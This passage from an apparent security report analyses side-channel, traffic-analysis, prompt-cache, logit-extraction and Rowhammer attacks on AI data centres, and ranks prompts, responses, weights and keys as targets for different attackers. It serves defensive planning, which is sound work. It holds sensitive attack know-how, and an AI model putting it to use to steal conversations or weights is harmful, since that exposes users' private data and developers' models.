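A jammer adds less protection if it is inside the shielded enclosure with the hidden sender. Suppose the enclosure weakens signals by 40 dB and the jammer is 22 dB stronger than the sender. If the jammer is outside, the signal that escapes is 62 dB below the noise. If the jammer is inside, the metal weakens the noise and the signal equally, so the signal is only 22 dB below the jammer's noise, though natural background noise may hide it further. MIRI's formula multiplies the effects of shielding and jamming. This is right when metal sheets separate the racks and the jammer is aimed at the receiving rack, but too optimistic when the receiving antenna is outside an enclosure that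 contains the jammer. However, a jammer inside the enclosure won't disturb radios elsewhere.

MIRI estimates that the parts for an enclosure for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks at $4 million each. The steel would cost less than $500. Power filters are probably the largest expense, but their price is uncertain because manufacturers mostly build them by hand to order. The estimate assumes mass production and excludes guards and inspections, which could cost more than the enclosures.

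### Dedicated machines

Giving a customer a whole GPU stops other customers from exploiting leftover memory, a shared cache or a neighbouring partition. Giving the customer a whole server also removes the delays that GPUs cause one another through shared host memory. RAND's fourth security level requires a separate room for a company's hardware, even in a cloud provider's building.

This isolation may cost nothing extra for large models because, as *CloakLM* notes, they typically fill whole servers anyway. It can be expensive for small models, since a customer who needs a seventh of an H100 has to pay for all of it. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, says that data centres may divide accelerators between customers to use them fully, and lists leaks between customers and side-channel attacks among the risks.

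A dedicated server doesn't separate the customer's own users from one another or reduce the hardware's emissions. It may make those emissions slightly easier to interpret, because no other customer's work is mixed into the signal.

### Scattering the weights in memory

*CloakLM*, published in June 2026, is software that protects weights from an attacker who can copy raw GPU memory or record the traffic between the host and the GPU. Serving software usually stores a model's layers in order and in long unbroken stretches, so the attacker can reconstruct the model without the serving software's record of what is stored where.

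*CloakLM* loads a model's layers in random order and scatters the weights over 2 MB memory pages. It can scatter them again while the server runs. The calculations don't change, because the GPU already translates the addresses that programs use into physical locations. It also fills idle capacity on the link to the host with dummy traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over that link.

The tests used three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on Nvidia L40-type cards.

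| Part of the defence | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Random order of layers | Negligible |
| Scattering the pages once | About 1.6 seconds on one GPU and up to 3 seconds on two |
| Dummy traffic during loading | 9 seconds for 8 billion weights, 16 for 14 billion, 36 for 30 billion |
| Prefill and decode between shuffles | No measurable slowdown |

Response times also remained stable when the software scattered the pages again every 1,500 passes. If the GPU has to stop for the full 1.6 seconds each time, the average pass takes about a millisecond longer. An L40 needs about 18 milliseconds to read 16 GB of weights, so the slowdown would be around 6%. Some users would also notice the pause. *CloakLM* describes the cards' memory as HBM, the stacked type in an H100, but L40 cards use conventional graphics memory, so the slowdown on an H100 may be different.

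An attack that tried different orders of memory segments rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without the defence, but couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time with it. This is unsurprising because 64 MB fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

An attacker doesn't have to try arrangements of the scattered pages at random. If a company has fine-tuned a public model, most pages will closely resemble pages of the original. An 8-billion-weight model fills about 8,000 pages, which an attacker could easily compare with the public version. Even if the model is secret, statistical patterns in the million or so weights on each page might show which pages belong together. *CloakLM* didn't test attacks of this kind. It claims only to make attacks harder, and its results don't establish how much harder they would be for someone who knows about the defence.

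The evidence on intercepted traffic is weaker still. The researchers simulated the interception in software and targeted a small classifier with two possible answers. Shuffling the layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, the same as guessing. The dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, a delay that matters little to an attacker with access to a server that runs for months.

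*CloakLM* excludes power measurements and other side channels. It changes where the weights are stored but not the order in which the GPU multiplies them, so it wouldn't stop a probe that records the multiplications.

Randomising the order of calculation would make an attack with the probe harder. Shuffling a kernel's nine weights multiplies the number of recordings an attacker needs by at least nine, so shuffling the 2,048 products behind each of Llama's token scores could multiply it by at least 2,048. But a GPU is fast because it reads neighbouring weights together, and using a new random order for every pass would disrupt this.

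A cheaper option might be to rearrange the numbers in the hidden state and the matching columns of the weight table each time the model loads. The scores stay the same because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. An eavesdropper's practice recordings from another machine should then be much less useful. This wouldn't stop an attacker who records the same server for weeks to recover its weights. The idea still needs testing.

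### What security standards ask for

RAND's first two levels have no measures against emissions. The table gives the main requirements of the other three for guarding and emissions.

| Level | Guarding | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Data centre guarded or locked at all times; regular sweeps for devices | No specific measure |
| 4 | Guards and digital systems on every access route | Protection against the simplest TEMPEST attacks, such as keeping the weights away from windows and thin shared walls |
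| 5 | Several armed guards; frequent, meticulous inspection of devices | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence; noise and delays on external connections; running time independent of the weights |

RAND reserves full TEMPEST protection for its fifth security level, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. It reports that many experts consider stealing all the weights directly through a side channel infeasible, because the weights are so large and the channels so slow, and it is more concerned about the theft of keys. The fourth level limits a server's total network output each year to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5%. For a 140 GB model, that averages about 1,800 bits per second. A hidden radio channel running at 1 kilobit per second would add more than half that amount, outside the operator's control.

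RAND judged the fifth level unattainable in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for reaching it. The draft calls for buildings that meet part of ICD 705, the US specification for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence, including its protection against emissions. It also calls for separate "red" and "black" zones, which in TEMPEST practice keep equipment handling unencrypted secrets away from other equipment, and for physical limits on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights.

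Ordinary standards require much less. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that they rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions outside classified settings. As an interim measure, it suggests starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding to them where necessary. An operator would have to add emissions protection, because NIST's control for following national emissions policy is "not part of any baseline", according to CSF Tools' *PE-19(1): National Emissions Policies and Procedures*. Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves the building and its perimeter to a separate NIST project. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a copy of a defence checklist, shows that even the US military requires TEMPEST measures only at some sites, depending on their location and the classification of their data. Under the checklist, these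 measures are considered at every site outside the continental United States but only at some inside it, presumably because foreign surroundings are harder to control.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drew on 21 experts and concluded that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels. It adds that outsiders have difficulty checking this because the designs are secret. It first recommends a security standard specifically for AI data centres, which would start from current best practice and later add protection against sophisticated states. It also recommends that governments fund research on hardening AI chips against side-channel attacks, securing supply chains and preventing the theft of weights.

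Outsiders can't easily tell what AI developers do about emissions. RAND's experts generally believed that many organisations had already adopted many of its measures, especially at the lower levels, but those levels don't cover emissions. RAND also accepts that companies can't responsibly publish all the details of their security, so the lack of a public statement about shielding would be weak evidence that a company doesn't use it.

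### Whether other threats should come first

Critics can object that money spent on shielding would do more good if companies spent it on software flaws and insiders. No published experiment has recovered a language model's weights, or an ordinary user's words, from the emissions of a data-centre GPU, whereas software attacks happen constantly. Even cutting a network off from the internet often fails in practice, and one expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be isolated had about 300 unintended communication events a year. An operator who installs a metal enclosure but leaves such connections open has blocked the less likely route. RAND generally recommends completing one security level before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply with each level.

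IAPS replies that security features are simpler and cheaper to include when a data centre is designed, and that adding them later is sometimes impossible. RAND makes a similar exception for organisations that need to reach several security levels within a few years, and advises them to start early on measures that take a long time. It also warns that better software security doesn't make up for a gap in physical security.

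MIRI's estimate partly weakens this reply. If an operator can add enclosures, filters and jammers later for half a percent of the price of the racks, waiting costs little. But the estimate covers only the hardware, and installing it in a working data centre would also take labour and probably require shutdowns. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for the site, such as its distance from public roads, the layout of its rooms and the space around its racks. Jammers and filters can wait until better experiments show a need for them. Banning phones near the servers and supervising technicians already makes sense, because both also protect against insiders.

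## How an attacker would rank prompts, responses and weights

An attacker choosing between prompts, responses and weights has to consider what each is worth, how many bits it contains, how often they can observe it, and what access they need. They also have to consider whether there is an easier way to get the same data. An attacker has little reason to record a GPU's emissions for months if an employee could copy the file in minutes.

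### Sizes and transfer times

At 17 bits per token, a 500-token reply contains at most 8,500 bits. The actual number is lower because ordinary text compresses well. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each contains 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits, about 66 million times as many as the reply. The table shows how long each target would take to send at 5 kilobits per second, which is within the range of the covert channels between GPU partitions.

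| Target | Bits | Time at 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One illness out of 60 | 6 | About a thousandth of a second |
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 0.05 seconds |
| A 500-token reply | 8,500 | 1.7 seconds |
| A 2,000-token prompt | 34,000 | 6.8 seconds |
| 524,000 LoRA weights of 16 bits | 8.4 million | 28 minutes |
| 70 billion weights of 8 bits | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | About 3.5 years |
| A model of one terabyte | 8 × 10¹² | About 51 years |

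These transfer times assume a planted program that deliberately sends the data. No experiment has shown that a GPU's emissions reveal text or weights at anything like this speed.

The last row is the most realistic for a leading model, since RAND puts the size of such models in the terabytes. Each conversation is small, but a server handles many at once. A server that handles 32 users and takes 8 milliseconds per pass produces 4,000 tokens, or 68,000 bits, per second, so a channel of 5 kilobits per second could carry only about one in 14 of its conversations. The small size of each conversation therefore helps an attacker who wants a particular conversation much more than an attacker who wants them all.

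Stealing part of a conversation is also more useful than stealing part of a model's weights. A tenth of a reply may contain the name or diagnosis the attacker wanted. A model won't run on a tenth of its weights, though RAND treats the usefulness of a partial set as an open question. However, an attacker interrupted while recording weights can resume the next day, but can't go back to record a missed conversation.

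### What prompts are worth

Prompts contain medical questions, unpublished source code, draft contracts and sometimes government business. Assistant software often adds emails, documents or search results to what the user typed before sending it to the model. In February 2026, The Register reported that the European Parliament had barred lawmakers from using AI tools, mainly because of fears about where the data could end up (quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*).

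Most prompts are worthless to a stranger, but a few are extremely valuable. The GPU's emissions don't include the user's name, so an attacker who records a shared server has to work out who wrote each prompt, or search for the valuable ones among thousands of ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or homework help. Prompts are therefore worth most to an attacker who already knows which machine or connection a particular person uses.

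The operator's standing instructions are less sensitive but easier to observe, because they come before every conversation. They can reveal how a company has adapted a model and which requests it refuses. But users have often extracted such instructions by prompting chatbots, so a side channel is rarely the easiest way to get them.

### What responses are worth

A response usually reveals the subject of the prompt and often repeats its details. It can be worth more to an attacker than the prompt, for example when a lawyer describes a case in general terms and the model writes a detailed strategy.

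An attacker could also use responses to train a copy of the model. In what RAND calls model distillation, the attacker sends many queries and trains another model to imitate the answers. Stealing other people's responses for this purpose makes little sense if the attacker can buy their own. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, generating a million responses of 500 tokens each would cost less than $2,500, though a provider would charge more than its costs. Sending the same responses over a channel of 5 kilobits per second would take nearly 20 days, and the attacker wouldn't have chosen the questions.

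Hidden reasoning is an exception. Some models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the provider shows users only a summary or nothing. The reasoning consists of ordinary tokens, so a leak that reveals the response token by token could also reveal the reasoning. The hidden text is more valuable than the answers because a competitor can't buy it. RAND lists learning from "explanation traces" among the newer ways to imitate a model. The reasoning may also contain private details that the model left out of its reply.

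### What weights are worth

RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At half a cent per thousand tokens, $78 million would pay for GPT-4 to process nearly 16 trillion tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. They also need the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

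The thief can then use the model without supervision. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, explains that the developer can no longer monitor requests and that a thief can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it. The developer can't take the weights back. Rodriguez objects that a better model will soon replace the stolen one. Nevo accepts that this matters in a race between countries, though he thinks a theft could still give the thief years of advantage. He still worries about misuse, because a model that can help with something terrible can still do so after a better one appears.

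An attacker has no reason to steal weights that the developer has already published, so if a company runs an unmodified open model, only its conversations and keys are worth stealing.

### Architecture and keys

A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), argues that knowing how to build a model can be worth more than the model itself, because a better training method also improves every later model. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a thief needs enough chips, data and engineers to use a training method, while stolen weights work almost immediately.

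An attacker with an antenna would obtain only a small part of this knowledge, because a GPU that answers questions doesn't run the software that selected the training data or improved the model afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some important ideas are short enough to leak in a casual conversation, so an attacker may learn them more easily by talking to researchers than by placing an antenna near a data centre.

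An attestation key is the best first target for an attacker who can physically open a server that uses confidential computing, because the key can give access to prompts, responses and weights.

### Cheaper ways to learn about conversations

Anyone who can observe a user's internet connection can learn something about the user's conversations without going near a GPU. Chat services normally send a response piece by piece as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words, but the sizes and timing of the packets still depend on the text.

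In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or used these patterns to detect the topics of prompts sent to 28 language models. They also tested the harder case of finding one conversation on a chosen topic, such as money laundering, among 10,000 others. For many models, they found 5% to 20% of the target conversations, and every conversation they flagged was on the chosen topic. If an internet provider monitored a million conversations, of which 100 concerned money laundering, it would identify between five and 20 of those 100 at these rates, with no false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

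Another leak comes from speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up a model by using little compute to guess several tokens and then checking them all at once. Predictable text produces more correct guesses and therefore arrives faster. Schneier on Security reproduces the summaries of two studies of this effect. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* identified the topic of conversations on open-source systems with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, it could distinguish between particular messages or infer the user's language. An active attacker could also recover phone numbers or credit card numbers from open-source systems.

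In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, the attacker again only had to pick the user's prompt from a list of 50. When the model chose its words with little randomness, the attack succeeded between 77.6% and 100% of the time, depending on the decoding method. With more randomness, accuracy for one method fell to 24%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing.

Traffic analysis is already better than an antenna for learning the subject of a conversation. It has worked on commercial services from any point along the connection, whereas no published experiment has identified a topic from the emissions of a data-centre GPU. The attacker also knows which user is being watched, because they choose the connection. Services can pad packets to random sizes, send tokens in groups or add dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each measure reduced the leak but none removed it, and they worked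 with providers on initial countermeasures.

A shared prompt cache can reveal more specific information. A server may keep the KV cache from one request and reuse it when another request begins with the same text, which saves work and lets the second response start sooner. If customers share this cache, an attacker can send a guessed opening and see whether the response starts unusually quickly, which would mean that somebody had recently sent the same opening.

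This works best when the attacker knows nearly all of the text. If a hospital uses a fixed form in which only the patient's surname is unknown, the attacker can test a list of 1,000 surnames with 1,000 guesses. An ordinary message is much harder to recover. Servers commonly store the cache in blocks of several tokens, and an attacker who doesn't know a block of 16 tokens has to guess all 16 correctly before seeing any difference. Providers can prevent the leak by giving each customer a separate cache, but their servers then have to repeat some work.

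### Copying a model through its interface

The most direct method uses the model's scores for each possible next token. The model calculates these scores as *z* = *Wh*, so every list of scores is a combination of the columns of *W*. If the hidden state *h* has 8,192 numbers, then even a million lists of 128,256 scores contain at most 8,192 linearly independent ones. An attacker who can obtain complete lists can count the independent ones to find the size of the hidden state. The same lists reveal *W*, except for the coordinates in which the model expresses *h*.

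RAND cites researchers who extracted such tables from several OpenAI models through ordinary access. In a model with 70 billion weights and the dimensions above, *W* would hold about 1.05 billion of them, or 1.5%. The earlier layers are harder to extract because the calculations between them aren't simple combinations. The experts RAND interviewed rated extracting a whole model this way anywhere from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". A provider can also hide the scores or limit how many it returns.

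Distillation doesn't need scores. It produces an imitation that may fail on questions unlike the ones the attacker asked, and the attacker still has to pay for training. But a competitor who mainly wants similar abilities may be satisfied with the imitation, and would then have little reason to recover billions of weights exactly.

### Insiders and software intrusion

Many people need access to a model to do their jobs. Nevo asks his interviewers to imagine 50 employees, each with a 98% chance of not stealing the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none steals them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With five employees, it would be about 90%. Nevo doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees they can trust even that much. The calculation mainly shows the benefit of letting fewer people read the weights. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

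An intruder who gets into the company's software can copy the weights at the speed of the company's network. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 70 billion 8-bit weights take just over nine minutes, compared with about 3.5 years over the 5-kilobit channel. Software attacks can also reach many organisations at once, while an eavesdropper with an antenna has to visit each building. Nevo describes the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers added a backdoor to a software update that 18,000 organisations installed, then chose more than 200 of them for further attack.

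Nevo considers machine-learning software "shockingly insecure" because companies develop it quickly and rely on huge amounts of other people's code. If he's right, an attacker who wants weights should look for a software flaw long before considering a probe.

### GPUThor and control of the host

A fault in GPU memory can give an attacker control of the whole computer. GPU memory stores bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. Reading the same rows very rapidly can make neighbouring rows lose charge, which flips some of their bits. This effect is called Rowhammer. If the flipped bits are in a page table, the record of which memory each program may use, a program can gain access to memory that belongs to other programs.

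Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, did this on an RTX A6000, a workstation card. An ordinary program redirected itself to other programs' memory and read cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. It then gained full administrator control of the host. The card's error-correcting memory (ECC) was off. Nvidia's main advice against Rowhammer was to turn ECC on, and the company had given this advice for a year, according to *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026).

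*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC doesn't fully protect GPU memory from bit flips. ECC can correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but three can pass unnoticed. Depending on the card, the attack flipped roughly 100 to 500 times as many bits per gigabyte as the best earlier GPU attack, so double and triple errors were common enough to exploit. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour.

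The A6000 takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program after detecting a double error, and Lin and colleagues needed less than one millisecond of that time to take over the host. This version of the attack works only if the host has turned off the IOMMU, a component that restricts which parts of host memory a GPU can reach. With a triple error, they succeeded even with the IOMMU on, but they found only one suitable triple error. Finding exploitable errors without triggering them took about four days, and the online phase of the attack took under two minutes.

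An attacker with administrator control of the host can normally read the conversations as text and copy all the weights, which is far more than any probe has recovered. The attacker in GPUThor needs no special equipment but must already be able to run programs on the GPU.

The result doesn't apply to every data centre. Lin and colleagues found no flipped bits on the GPUs they tested with HBM, the type of memory in the H100, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. With ECC enabled, they demonstrated the takeover only on a machine with a single customer. Before GPUThor appeared, Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside research.

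### RAND's classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity (OC). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same definitions.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Capable individual hackers | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
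| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, for their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are in OC3 because they start with access, even though most have much less money and expertise than a criminal group. The price of the equipment is therefore a poor guide to who could carry out a physical attack. An OC1 attacker could afford the parts for TEE.fail, which cost less than $1,000, but would struggle to get inside the server and control its operating system.

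RAND lists side channels as one of 38 ways to steal weights. The 32 experts it interviewed placed side channels among the methods they disagreed about most. Across all the methods, the experts agreed more about what weaker attackers can do than about what states can do. RAND worries more about attackers using side channels to steal keys than to steal whole models. It also suggests that GPUs may leak more than older types of chip because their designs are relatively new.

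None of the real side-channel cases that RAND describes involved stealing data through a GPU's emissions. In one, the CIA used microphones below an Egyptian embassy to pick up sounds from a cipher machine. The GPU attacks in the studies discussed earlier were all experiments on equipment the researchers owned or rented. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because passively recording emissions leaves no trace in the victim's logs. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

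### Rankings for four attackers

The table ranks the targets by how worthwhile each would be for attackers with different kinds of access. The rankings and the choice of RAND class are judgements. They assume that the model's weights are secret.

| Attacker | RAND class | Order of targets | Most promising route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | OC2 or OC3 | Responses, prompts, weights | Shared caches or leftover memory |
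| Nearby eavesdropper | OC2 or OC3 | Prompts, responses, weights | Encrypted network traffic |
| Data-centre insider | OC3 | Weights, prompts, responses | Copying files or stealing a key |
| State service seeking technology | OC4 or OC5 | Weights, responses, prompts | Software intrusion or a recruited insider |
| State service seeking intelligence | OC4 or OC5 | Prompts, responses, weights | Network traffic or software intrusion |

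A co-tenant would rank responses first, because LeftoverLocals and SparLeak both recovered words from responses, while SparLeak obtained only selected facts about prompts. A co-tenant who can break the GPU's memory isolation, as in GPUBreach, would probably rank the weights first, because they could copy a secret model and sell it.

A nearby eavesdropper would learn more from a person's Wi-Fi or internet connection than from a GPU, so the order in the table reflects what network traffic reveals, mainly the topic of the prompt. An antenna is useful for learning the model's architecture, as in ModelSpy, if the target is an office computer with a gaming card. In a data centre, noise from neighbouring machines makes even this doubtful. Weights come last because the eavesdropper would need millions of clean recordings and can't choose the model's inputs.

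A data-centre insider is in the best position to steal weights and has good reason to rank them first. Stolen weights could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a buyer, whereas the insider would have to search through many conversations to find a valuable one. An administrator could copy the weights file, and a technician without a password might take a storage drive or attach a tap. If the company uses confidential computing, a cryptographic key should rank above prompts, responses and weights. A blackmailer who knows which server handles a particular customer might reasonably rank prompts first.

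A state service's ranking depends on its purpose. A $10 million OC4 operation is good value if it obtains the weights of a model that cost $78 million to train. An OC5 operation could cost $1 billion, enough to train several models of that generation, so on cost alone it makes sense only for a more expensive model, unless the state lacks the chips and engineers to train its own. A state seeking technology would rank responses second because they may include hidden reasoning that it can use for training.

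A state intelligence service would want the conversations of particular officials, scientists or dissidents. It may also be able to order a company in its own country to hand over data, which would yield more than any antenna could. Emissions become more attractive when the target is a classified or isolated system with few software connections. In such a system, the best target would probably be a key or a particular conversation.

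### Weights first or conversations first

The argument for protecting weights first is that their theft could do the most harm, and that harm can't be undone. One copy gives the thief unlimited use of the model, and the developer can't warn or compensate everyone its misuse might hurt. Attackers can also observe the weights for as long as they like, and insiders and software intruders can already steal all of them. These are good reasons to spend most of a developer's security budget on access controls and software security, but they do little to justify shielding, because weights are the target that emissions are least likely to expose completely.

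An attacker might rank conversations first because they are small and there is evidence that they can be recovered. Researchers have recovered most of the words in a response through shared hardware and leftover memory, and some words from a Raspberry Pi's emissions. No physical attack has recovered a complete language model. An attacker who can't steal a model can also imitate it or wait for an open model of similar ability, but a conversation has no substitute. Its contents, such as a medical record or diplomatic position, may remain sensitive long after the model that processed them is obsolete.

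The objection to ranking conversations first is that most are worth little, and attackers have easier ways to learn about the valuable ones. The difference in size between a reply and a model can be calculated, and the success rates come from experiments. It is a matter of judgement how well those experiments apply to a busy data centre, and how the misuse of a stolen model compares with the exposure of people's private lives.

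On balance, the evidence suggests that a developer should put weights first in its overall security, but keys and conversations first in its defences against emissions. A company that serves only public models has no weights to protect, so it should put conversations first in both. The ranking for emissions would change if someone showed how to read individual products inside a Tensor Core, because that would remove most of the computation that now makes stealing weights impractical.
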